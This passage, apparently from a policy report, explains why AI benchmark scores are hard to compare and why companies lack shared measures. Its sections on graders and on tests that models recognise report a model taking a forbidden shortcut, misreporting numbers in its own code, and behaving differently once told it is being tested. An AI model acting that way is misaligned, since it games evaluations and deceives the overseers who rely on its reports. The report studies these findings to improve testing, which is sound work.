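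The researchers at Princeton University who raised this problem with NIST divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill:

- consistency, or whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions;
- robustness, or whether it copes when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
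- safety, or how serious its failures are.

Researchers applied twelve metrics in more than 500 benchmark runs of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents often handled technical faults such as connection timeouts well, but could fail when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so a company could not rely on them to pass difficult cases to a person. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund. A plain accuracy score counts this the same as a harmless formatting mistake.

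The argument about consistency is strongest for products of middling accuracy. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time in each of five runs can fail on at most 5% of the questions overall, so it must get at least 95% of them right every time. Severity still matters at that level, since one failure in a hundred could be a deleted database. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used few benchmarks. Vendors could also choose which of the twelve additional metrics to report, so the metrics would help a buyer only if every vendor had to report the same ones.

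### Different questions

Question difficulty can affect a score more than model quality does. In the résumé tests by Castleman and colleagues, the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored up to 97% on easy pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored as low as 87% on hard ones. A vendor with the weaker model could therefore publish the higher score by using easier pairs.

Two products tested on the same benchmark may not have answered the same questions, either. Testers sometimes run only part of a benchmark to save money, and its makers may correct it after publication. The Princeton researchers found that errors in τ-bench's answer key caused some correct solutions to be marked wrong, which made agents that were confident and right look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with a verified answer key, predictability scores rose for almost every agent, although the agents had not changed. If one vendor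 used the original set and another the corrected one, their scores would differ for a reason unrelated to either product.

### Different prompts, tools and effort

Two testers can also ask the same question but request different kinds of answer, such as a score or a yes or no. MiniMax-M3 responded to missing qualifications with only one of these two formats.

The results in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a study of 34 models on six benchmarks, suggest that the format of an answer can badly distort scores. Six of the models had the same accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, on four benchmarks and differed by at most one point on the other two. They included two versions of BLOOM, one more than ten times the size of the other. All six averaged 24%, about what guessing would achieve with four possible answers. Such different models are very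 unlikely to be equally knowledgeable. More probably, they gave the same letter for nearly every question, or the scoring software read their answers that way, so scores like these are weak evidence of the models' knowledge.

Effort includes the number of attempts, the number of models a product can call on, and the money spent on each answer. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how much a normal benchmark score leaves out by not accounting for this effort. It covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks in areas such as coding, medicine and factual accuracy. For each benchmark, it takes the best single model as a baseline, then calculates the best result a combination of models could achieve at the same cost. Choosing the best model for each question cut the error rate by 54%, and also allowing several attempts raised the reduction to 82%. If the best single model got 15% of the questions wrong,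 those reductions would leave about 7% and 3%.

These figures are an upper limit, because the calculation assumes a perfect selector that always keeps the best answer. A real product's selector is imperfect. It can come close to the limit where answers are easy to check, for instance by running code, but a hiring tool has no such check on whether it picked the better applicant. Still, the possible gain is many times larger than the two-point difference between the chatbots. The study also found that a combination could match the best single model at 85% lower cost, so a buyer can judge little about value for money from a score reported without a budget.

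### Different graders

The grader of free-text answers can also change a score. Suppose a chatbot answers 85% of questions correctly, and a grader rejects 2% of the correct answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. The reported score will be 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 85%. With a more lenient grader that accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the same chatbot scores about 88%. Changing only the grader raises the score by 3 points, which is more than the difference the buyer is looking at.

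The errors in τ-bench came from a fixed answer key. Graders that read a model's work are also hard to check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an example from tests of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 that tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The automated grader marked some attempts as cheating, and after skimming them peralice assumed that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported numbers used in its own code, which made a real difference to its solutions.

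The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking a grader for bias as well as accuracy. A grader that errs equally often on every product mostly shrinks the gap between their scores, while one that gives higher scores to one product's style can reverse their ranking.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination could produce the whole gap between the two chatbots. Suppose the chatbot that scored 87% would get only 85% of new questions right, but has memorised the answers to a random share m of the test. Its expected score is 0.85 + 0.15 × m, because memorising helps only with questions it would otherwise have got wrong. That score reaches 87% when m is about 0.13, or about 67 of the 500 questions.

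*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect both memorised text and a real ability to handle similar questions. Models also depend to varying degrees on a question's exact wording, and this dependence was linked to how much of the test had leaked. The study compares a model to a student who, in some cases, has received the whole exam beforehand.

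Given the link with wording, a buyer could test for contamination by rewording the questions and seeing whose score falls. A fall does not prove contamination, though, since the Princeton agents were also sensitive to rewording. Unpublished questions, like those in NIST's AITE programme, give clearer evidence. PYMNTS reports that NIST gives dataset contributors comparative results for leading models in return. If NIST extended the programme to hiring, an employers' association could contribute résumés and learn how several models handle them, without any employer having to organise the tests.

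### Small samples

Even if the two chatbots faced the same kind of questions under the same conditions, 85% and 87% might not be different results. Suppose each vendor drew its own random sample of 500 questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample to another. For a score p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p) / n):

- for the chatbot at 85%, √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 1.6 points;
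- for the chatbot at 87%, √(0.87 × 0.13 / 500) = 1.5 points;
- for the difference between them, √(1.6² + 1.5²) = 2.2 points.

The 2-point gap is smaller than its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 points in favour of the first chatbot to 6.3 points in favour of the second. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Two equally good chatbots would show a gap at least this large about 36% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, each vendor would need about 4,700 questions.

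Using the same questions for both chatbots is cheaper. With separate samples, one chatbot may score higher because it happened to get easier questions. With a shared set, both face the same difficulty, and only the questions on which they disagree affect the gap. If b is the number that only the second chatbot answers correctly and c the number that only the first does, the gap is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is:

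√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In each shared set below, the second chatbot gets ten more of the 500 questions right, so the gap is always 2 percentage points.

| Test | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | – | – | 2.2 points | −2.3 to 6.3 |
| Same questions | 25 | 35 | 1.5 points | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| Same questions | 10 | 20 | 1.1 points | −0.1 to 4.1 |
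| Same questions | 5 | 15 | 0.9 points | 0.3 to 3.7 |

The interval excludes zero only in the last row. The more often the chatbots succeed and fail on the same questions, the more precise the comparison becomes. A buyer cannot calculate how often that happens from the two totals, so vendors would have to publish their result for each question, which few buyers can demand.

### The benchmark's own questions and the wider class

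These intervals treat the 500 questions as a sample from a much larger supply. Sometimes a tester cares only about the questions in the benchmark, and then the uncertainty is different. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication numbered AI 800-3, separate the two cases:

- Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
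- Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that are similar to those in the benchmark.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same best estimate but different margins of error. If a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 425 of 500 right, its benchmark accuracy is 85% with no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. The best estimate of its generalized accuracy is also 85%, but with a standard error of 1.6 points, because another 500 questions might have been easier or harder. Repeating the same test would not reduce that error, but using more questions would.

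Repeating the test does help for a chatbot whose answers vary at random, with an 85% chance of success on every question. Ten runs would cut the standard error from 1.6 points to about 0.5. Most real models are somewhere between these extremes, so a tester has to know how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from the model's inconsistency.

Keller and colleagues estimate this with generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, such a model gives every language model an ability a and every question a difficulty d, and links them to the probability p of a correct answer:

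log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A language model with an ability of 2 would have an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method is "mixed" because it treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions and estimates a fixed ability for each language model.

The researchers applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of language models differed significantly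 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim to beat a competitor on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that its model is better at difficult science questions in general.

Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models in the analysis, so a subset with fewer of them would raise most scores. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. When a vendor reports results on "expert" questions, those questions were therefore not necessarily harder for its model.

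Results on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks support the Princeton argument about averages. A set of the models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models tended to do consistently well or badly on a given table question, and their results differed more between questions. On the fallacy task, results for a single question varied more from run to run. A company could find and avoid the hard table questions but would have more trouble predicting failures on the fallacy questions.

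The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as one about how difficulty is distributed, though the method offers some ways to check them. Generalized accuracy also covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If a résumé test includes nobody with a career break, even a narrow interval does not show how the tool treats such applicants. A confidence interval also does not correct for leaked questions or a lenient grader, so it can make a badly designed test look precise.

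### A model's score and a system's score

Some published scores describe the model inside a product, and others describe the whole system. The controls around a model can make a very large difference, as tests by Roy and colleagues showed for unauthorised requests.

Filters have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, and a filter catches four-fifths of the rest. Users then see unacceptable answers 2% of the time. China's 90% pass mark applies before filtering, so a provider that reports 92% under that standard may have a safer product than a competitor that reports 95% for a filtered service.

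A product may also use several models. One that sends legal questions to one model and arithmetic to another could outperform either model alone, as the results in *The Capability Frontier* suggest. A buyer would then learn little about the product from the component models' published scores, even if every score were accurate.

### Tests that models recognise

Comparing two products' scores also assumes that each product behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may not hold. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often recognise a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Such changes may also become harder to spot. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several of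 the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

A model's score can rise or fall when the model recognizes that it is being tested. In the case that peralice examined, Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The newer model was better by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 with it, so the line doubled the apparent improvement. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, who chose the most telling case from earlier experiments, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

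Hsu and Arnesen, two OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming a correct or an incorrect objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Some of the gap may still reflect differences between the tasks, which were comparable but not identical.

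The two findings may be compatible. In the added line, peralice mentioned both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, so the line may have worked like the objectives that Hsu and Arnesen supplied. Either way, a buyer cannot correct for test recognition by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the effect vary by model and test.

A different solution is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take real conversations from a recent release, remove identifying details and use them to simulate how a new model would behave in deployment. They hope this will also help with two other problems with ordinary tests, which cover too few situations and use questions unlike those users ask. The method suits a company with many past conversations, but a start-up has none. Two vendors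 with different customers would also have different tests, so their results would be more realistic but harder to compare.

### Identical conditions or best performance

Comparability and realism conflict in ordinary testing too. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 84% on a test using the same prompt. Each vendor then writes the best prompt it can for its own model, and A scores 87% and B 85%. Which model ranks higher depends on whether they share a prompt or each uses its vendor's best one.

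Testing both products under identical conditions prevents a vendor from gaining an advantage through extra tuning and makes the test easier to repeat. But no prompt is neutral, so one product's low score may mean only that the prompt suited the other better. Testing each product at its best avoids this problem, though the score then also depends on the tester's skill and budget. An independent laboratory with a week for testing will probably get lower scores from a model than the company that built it.

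The Network's three principles for designing a test are comparability, external validity, and cost control. External validity is the degree to which results carry over to real conditions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate it. Controlling costs limits how far a tester can pursue the other two principles.

The comparison is easiest for a buyer of finished products. It can send both products the same questions and use one grader for all the answers, leaving each vendor's settings as customers will get them because the vendor's tuning is part of what it is buying. A company choosing a model to build on could first test each model with a common prompt, then give each an equal budget for improvement, and report both results. Equal budgets are hard to define because an expert gets more out of ten attempts at a prompt than a beginner does,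 but stating the budget at least lets others repeat the test.

For tests of dangerous abilities, a model's best performance is the better basis for a score, because an attacker may find a prompt that works even if the model fails to help with a cyberattack under a standard one.

### Agreed standards or better reporting

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to the way governments and companies often discuss AI tests as if people had already agreed on them. A standard, by the NIST definition they use, is an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised organisation usually approves. In other fields, people agree on a standard and then test products against it, but Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the tests have come first and taken the standard's place. New benchmarks appear constantly, and there is little consensus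 about which to use for what, so a company can pick the ones that suit it. Many of the companies that sell AI also write the tests, and by publishing one for bias or child safety, a company can present itself as an expert on that subject.

The seven differences above support much of this argument. A score of 87% has no agreed meaning, unlike a measurement made under an established standard. The essay's evidence about policy is weaker. It consists largely of public statements and does not establish how often a regulator has accepted a company's own test in place of a rule. Abdu and Jacobs also quote testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote, he asks for research to make standards meaningful,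 not for a delay.

Another view is that companies can keep their own tests as long as they report them properly. NIST's voluntary practices for benchmark tests, which aim at validity, transparency and reproducibility, fit this approach. Good reporting would solve more than the essay suggests. If a vendor published the benchmark version, the prompts, the grader and the result for every question, a buyer could see when two scores were not comparable, and could sometimes correct for the differences. With the counts from the fairness example, an employer could calculate both the selection rates and the error rates, whichever the vendor had advertised. Reporting rules could also come sooner than a full standard, since European committees started their separate project on accuracy only in August 2026.

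But even perfect reporting can't replace a test that nobody ran. If one vendor tested on easy pairs of résumés and the other on hard pairs, readers would know that the scores aren't comparable, but not which tool is better. Many small employers also couldn't use thousands of individual results. And someone has to decide whether a hiring tool should have equal selection rates or equal error rates across groups. That is a decision about what applicants are owed, and a vendor's technical staff have no special authority to make it.

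Abdu and Jacobs have the better argument on this last point. They want "meaningful standards" to "precede evaluations", with experts on the harm and the people affected by it helping to define what the tests measure. They do not expect this to remove the politics, and they acknowledge that companies have also had too much influence over ordinary standards. Agreeing on a metric would not be enough either. New York's law fixed the formula for every hiring tool it covers, but the results were still hard to compare because auditors used different data. A standard for hiring tools would have to specify the metric and a common set of questions, and require vendors to report the rest of the protocol.

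## What companies measure now, and why they lack common measures

Most developers of leading AI models test on the same public benchmarks for mathematics, coding and science, which gives buyers a common starting point. But few publish results on shared benchmarks for safety, fairness or factual accuracy. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, lists which of nine benchmarks of each kind developers reported for seven well-known models.

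| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Safety and responsibility benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers of seven AI models reported 36 of 63 possible results on capability benchmarks and 5 of 63 on safety and responsibility benchmarks. The safety and responsibility benchmarks include BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SimpleQA, which tests factual accuracy. No capability benchmark covers all seven models, because Grok 4.1 has no capability results. The models date from 2025, and developers may report more for their current ones.

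A developer may have tested its model even if the entry is empty. Stanford HAI cautions that the leading developers run internal evaluations, attack their own models and test whether the models behave as intended, but rarely disclose the results on benchmarks that others use. A buyer therefore can't tell a developer that never tested for bias from one that tested, found a problem and didn't disclose it.

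The best-known public ranking sites mostly cover reasoning, coding and mathematics, so they don't fill this gap. HELM Safety, a Stanford test suite, runs the same safety benchmarks on models from many developers. But most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on it, so the scores give buyers little help in telling them apart.

Factual accuracy gets more attention, but it has no agreed definition. Vectara measures how often a model adds false information when it summarises news articles. Artificial Analysis asks 6,000 questions in six fields and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. Both publish a "hallucination rate". An experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 5.3% on Vectara's test, and DeepSeek V3.2 has one of 82% on Artificial Analysis's. A vendor that built a product on DeepSeek V3.2 could truthfully quote either kind of figure.

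### The fall in the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, with one point for each of 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Much of the fall may come from changes in the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also entered the index for the first time, with low scores, and without them the 2025 average would be about 46.

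Cooperation made an even larger difference. In 2024, 14 companies prepared reports for the researchers, which included a lot of information that had not been public. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers searched for public information on the other six. The seven averaged 54 points and the six averaged 25. Open companies are probably more willing to take part, so the gap does not show how much the other six would have gained by preparing a report. But much of the drop from 58 to 40 could reflect companies that stopped cooperating, or never started, rather than companies that withdrew information.

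Companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, although it prepared a report in both years.

The 2025 testing figures are more useful than the trend because they don't depend on comparison with the earlier index. They cover the main model of each of 13 companies as of May 2025.

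| Subject of the test | Companies that published results | Companies that also published enough code and prompts to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of safeguards | 3 | 0 |

None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders could not rule out contamination even for the capability results, which the companies published most readily.

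### Who tests for social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked more closely at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored each report on each subject:

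- 0 if it contained no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias;
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A study found by searching for bias tests almost certainly contains one, whereas a developer's report counted even if it didn't mention bias. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a badly designed test could earn a 3 if the report described it in detail.

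Changes within the same company are better evidence. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent release studied. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern. Across developers, reporting on environmental costs dropped significantly after the third quarter of 2023. These companies had already shown they could do the tests or calculations, so a lack of methods cannot explain why they stopped publishing the results.

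Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they cannot learn from its answers how much electricity its training used or what its data workers earned. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and hardly any outside studies covered them.

### Newer counts of published results

Several of the same researchers have since built a database of published test results, described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). It contains about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

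Results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs came from only one party each, so there was no second published result to check them against. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The missing settings make these differences hard to explain.

The researchers drew on a community repository and on automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, so some of the missing settings may be in a developer's technical report that nobody has entered. But a buyer would also have to find that report. Different sources can also list the same model under different names, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

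Products other than chatbots have even less documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries about safety. Only four of the agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documentation of 14 image and video generators for tests related to child sexual abuse material. Among those with a model or system card (a document in which a developer describes a model and its tests), only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to the subject. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. The researchers note that these companies may still have safeguards.

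### What ordinary businesses do

Most businesses buy AI rather than develop it, and much less is known about how they test it. For the AI Index, Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in many industries and regions in 2024 and 2025. The survey measures the maturity of "responsible AI" work on a four-level scale. Businesses at level 1 have developed basic practices, those at level 2 are integrating them, those at level 3 have all the necessary practices in place, and those at level 4 have comprehensive, fully working practices. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, and the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%.

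Respondents named these main obstacles in 2025:

- gaps in knowledge and training (59%);
- limited resources or budget (48%);
- regulatory uncertainty (41%);
- technical limitations (38%);
- resistance within the organisation (26%);
- lack of support from executives (14%).

The survey also asked businesses which rules and standards influence their decisions. The EU's data protection law came first at 60%, followed by the AI Act at 43%, ISO/IEC 42001 at 36% and NIST's risk framework at 33%. Being influenced by a standard is much weaker than complying with it, so the 36% does not mean that over a third of businesses are certified. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework contains a metric for the product.

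The survey cannot show whether any of these businesses tests its AI, or how. Its questions cover practices and policies, and the leaders who answered for their organisations may not know how their staff check a tool. A business could truthfully place itself at level 3 without ever measuring an error rate. The reported obstacles apply to responsible AI work in general, so they are only indirect evidence about why common measures are missing. The survey also leaves out China.

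Only 30% of respondents considered fairness a relevant risk, down from 34% in 2024, and the share actively reducing that risk fell from 29% to 22%. This is worrying for people who apply for jobs through AI tools. Over the same period, the share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Many businesses don't use AI to make decisions about people, which partly explains why fewer work on fairness than on inaccuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain why the fairness figures fell.

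*Industry temperature check* (December 2022), an older study from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), covers testing itself in more detail. It draws on ministerial roundtables, a symposium, interviews and an online survey. Developers, buyers and firms that sell assessments took part. The study dates from before most businesses used language models, so it is better evidence of lasting problems than of current practice.

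Participants told CDEI that each firm selling assessments might use its own metrics or measurement techniques, which made it hard to choose between firms. Some companies used a published standard to decide which qualities to check, such as robustness, and then developed their own ways of checking them, so companies that follow the same standard can end up with different measures.

In recruitment, many organisations bought their tools from outside suppliers, had little AI expertise and sometimes assumed that the supplier had made the necessary checks. Many did not know that they might have to monitor the tools themselves. Respondents from the sector ranked lack of skills and lack of demand as their most pressing barriers, though there were fewer of them than in the other sectors.

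Ready-made tools do not reliably make up for a lack of specialists. The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed used or recommended faulty metrics. A business that chose a tool because it had no specialists is unlikely to notice such a fault.

Outside assessors also lack a settled procedure. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure with interview questions, a rubric for rating a system and a template for the final report. They argue that a standard procedure matters because many organisations lack the resources to design their own. They tried theirs on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts about whether it was sound and usable. The interviews are therefore better evidence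 for the procedure's design than for why common measures are lacking. Early testing also showed a need for flexibility, which will make results harder to compare if assessors use it to change what they measure.

### Eight explanations

Researchers and companies give several explanations for the lack of common measures. These explanations apply very differently to a large developer, which has money and full access to its model, than to a small deployer, which may have neither. The hiring-tool company falls between the two.

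| Explanation | Large developers | Small deployers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature science | Explains some gaps | Explains some gaps | Interviews, though past reports contradict part of it |
| Slow standards | Weak | Moderate | Surveys |
| Cost and skills | Weak | Strong | Surveys and interviews |
| Dependence on suppliers | Weak | Strong for some properties | Interviews and counts of disclosures |
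| Legal and reputational risk | Strong for publishing, weak for testing | Little evidence | Interviews on reputation, mostly inference on law |
| Benefits that go to rivals | Plausible | Plausible for vendors | Inference |
| Unequal seats on committees | Plausible | Plausible | Inference |
| No duty to use a common measure | Strong | Moderate | Interviews and patterns of disclosure |

### Immature science

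Some properties have no good general test. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers and heard that most kinds of social impact had no meaningful evaluations, and that new ones took a long time to design. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context, and Stanford HAI says the same about fairness.

This explains why there is no universal fairness score, but not why developers leave existing tests out of their reports. BBQ has been available since 2021, and a model's resistance to attack can be measured in much the same way for any product. It is even harder to find a scientific reason for omitting prompt templates and temperatures, because testers have to choose these settings to run the test.

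The argument is also weaker for a single kind of product than for AI as a whole. Castleman and colleagues edited résumés to measure whether models notice missing qualifications, and they did not first have to work out how to measure fairness everywhere. Vendors of hiring tools could adopt such a test now and improve it later.

### Slow standards

Committees have taken longer to write standards than companies take to release new models, and the European accuracy standard is still at an early stage. Businesses respond by waiting. Participants in the British study hesitated to spend money on assessment methods that might not fit later regulation, and regulatory uncertainty was the third most common obstacle in the AI Index survey.

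Waiting for a standard is sensible for a small company that can afford to set up a testing programme only once. A large developer releases several models a year and has to test each one anyway, so it could easily change its metrics when a standard is published.

The main evidence against this explanation is that developers began reporting results on capability benchmarks such as GPQA and SWE-bench even though no formal standard required it. The lack of a standard therefore doesn't by itself prevent common measures, although it removes one way of creating them.

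### Cost and skills

The strongest support for this explanation comes from the surveys. Knowledge gaps and limited budgets were the two most common obstacles in 2025, and knowledge gaps had become more common since 2024. A lack of skills also ranked as a high priority in finance and self-driving vehicles, the two other sectors that CDEI examined.

The evidence on whether cost is a barrier is more mixed. Participants in the British study often described standards as expensive to adopt, especially for small firms. But when survey respondents chose their three most pressing barriers, the cost of standards appeared only in the vehicle sector, as a low priority. Companies may well find standards expensive but consider other problems more urgent.

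Budgets for responsible AI vary widely with company size. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more. Most companies with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. A small employer with one person responsible for both software and data protection cannot write 500 pairs of résumés for each kind of job.

Large developers have much less of an excuse. A nonprofit interviewee mentioned a shortage of research staff, but the biggest companies already pay for extensive internal tests, and publishing the settings of a finished test takes very little work. *Evaluation Cards* (Kennedy et al.) points out that filling in a separate form for every reporting scheme duplicates work, and it extracts the information automatically for that reason. Avoiding duplicate work is a good reason for developers to ignore another form, but it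 doesn't justify leaving the settings out of their own reports.

### Dependence on suppliers

A deployer can't measure everything about a model that someone else built. Nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If the developers of those models don't disclose which test questions were in the training data, the companies that build on them can't find out.

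Model updates can also make a company's test results out of date. Six of the 13 developers in the transparency index had not published how they number and retire versions of their models, so a hiring-tool company that buys from one of them may not know that the model has changed since its last test.

Still, a deployer can test a lot without the supplier's help. The hiring-tool company can send pairs of résumés through its own product, count the results and publish them, even if it knows nothing about the training data. An employer can do the same if the vendor gives it access. Missing information from suppliers therefore explains gaps in what deployers know about contamination, training and updates, but not why vendors of finished products have not agreed on a test of the output.

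Large developers depend on suppliers too, mainly for environmental figures. The emissions from a given amount of electricity vary with where the data centre is, and one interviewee complained that some providers of computing power "will not tell you the zip code".

### Legal and reputational risk

A company that publishes a poor result gives customers a reason to leave and may give evidence to someone suing it. Of the 13 developers, 12 published capability tests but only four published risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that good capability results help sales, whereas reporting risks could make lawsuits more likely.

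In the interviews, developers spoke directly about reputation. One interviewee from a commercial developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided reporting on it because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that developers downplay bias in the current political climate. The legal part of the explanation is closer to an inference, but it is consistent with Workday's use of attorney-client privilege to protect its bias tests and with employers in New York declining to publish audits they had paid for.

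Fear of harm can also encourage testing. One interviewee said that companies run evaluations to reduce their exposure and decide which risks to accept. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has good reason to test thoroughly in private and publish little, which is the pattern Stanford HAI describes.

The risk does not stop every company from publishing, since IBM released a risk test in enough detail for others to repeat it. But a shared benchmark carries more risk than a private test because it lets a claimant compare the company with its competitors. A court or regulator could then ask why the company's error rate was, for example, twice as high as theirs. Several researchers have proposed legal protection for companies that report in good faith. This could encourage companies to publish, but injured people would still need to be able to sue over the harm itself.

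### Benefits that go to rivals

Economists would expect companies to invest too little in a shared test, because competitors get most of the benefit when a company pays for one. Suppose a set of hidden hiring tests costs €1 million to write and would save ten vendors €300,000 each, or €3 million in total, that they now spend on separate tests for customers. A vendor that paid for the tests by itself would lose €700,000, while its nine rivals would gain €300,000 each.

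If n companies each gain b from a test that costs c, the test is worth building when n × b is greater than c, but a company acting alone has a reason to build it only when b is greater than c. When c lies between b and n × b, nobody builds the test unless the companies share the cost or someone else pays.

This explanation is inferred from incentives, and neither the surveys nor the interviews measure its effect. The problem also has a remedy, because MLCommons already brings competing companies together to produce a shared safety benchmark, and university researchers release many others for free. The cost of the test is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

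Comparison itself may be a larger deterrent. A shared measure hurts vendors that rank poorly, and few can be sure before the first test that they will rank well. Scores in the transparency index may reflect this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. The researchers think these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. Similar legal advice or similar worries about trade secrets could also explain why the scores are close.

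### Unequal seats on standards committees

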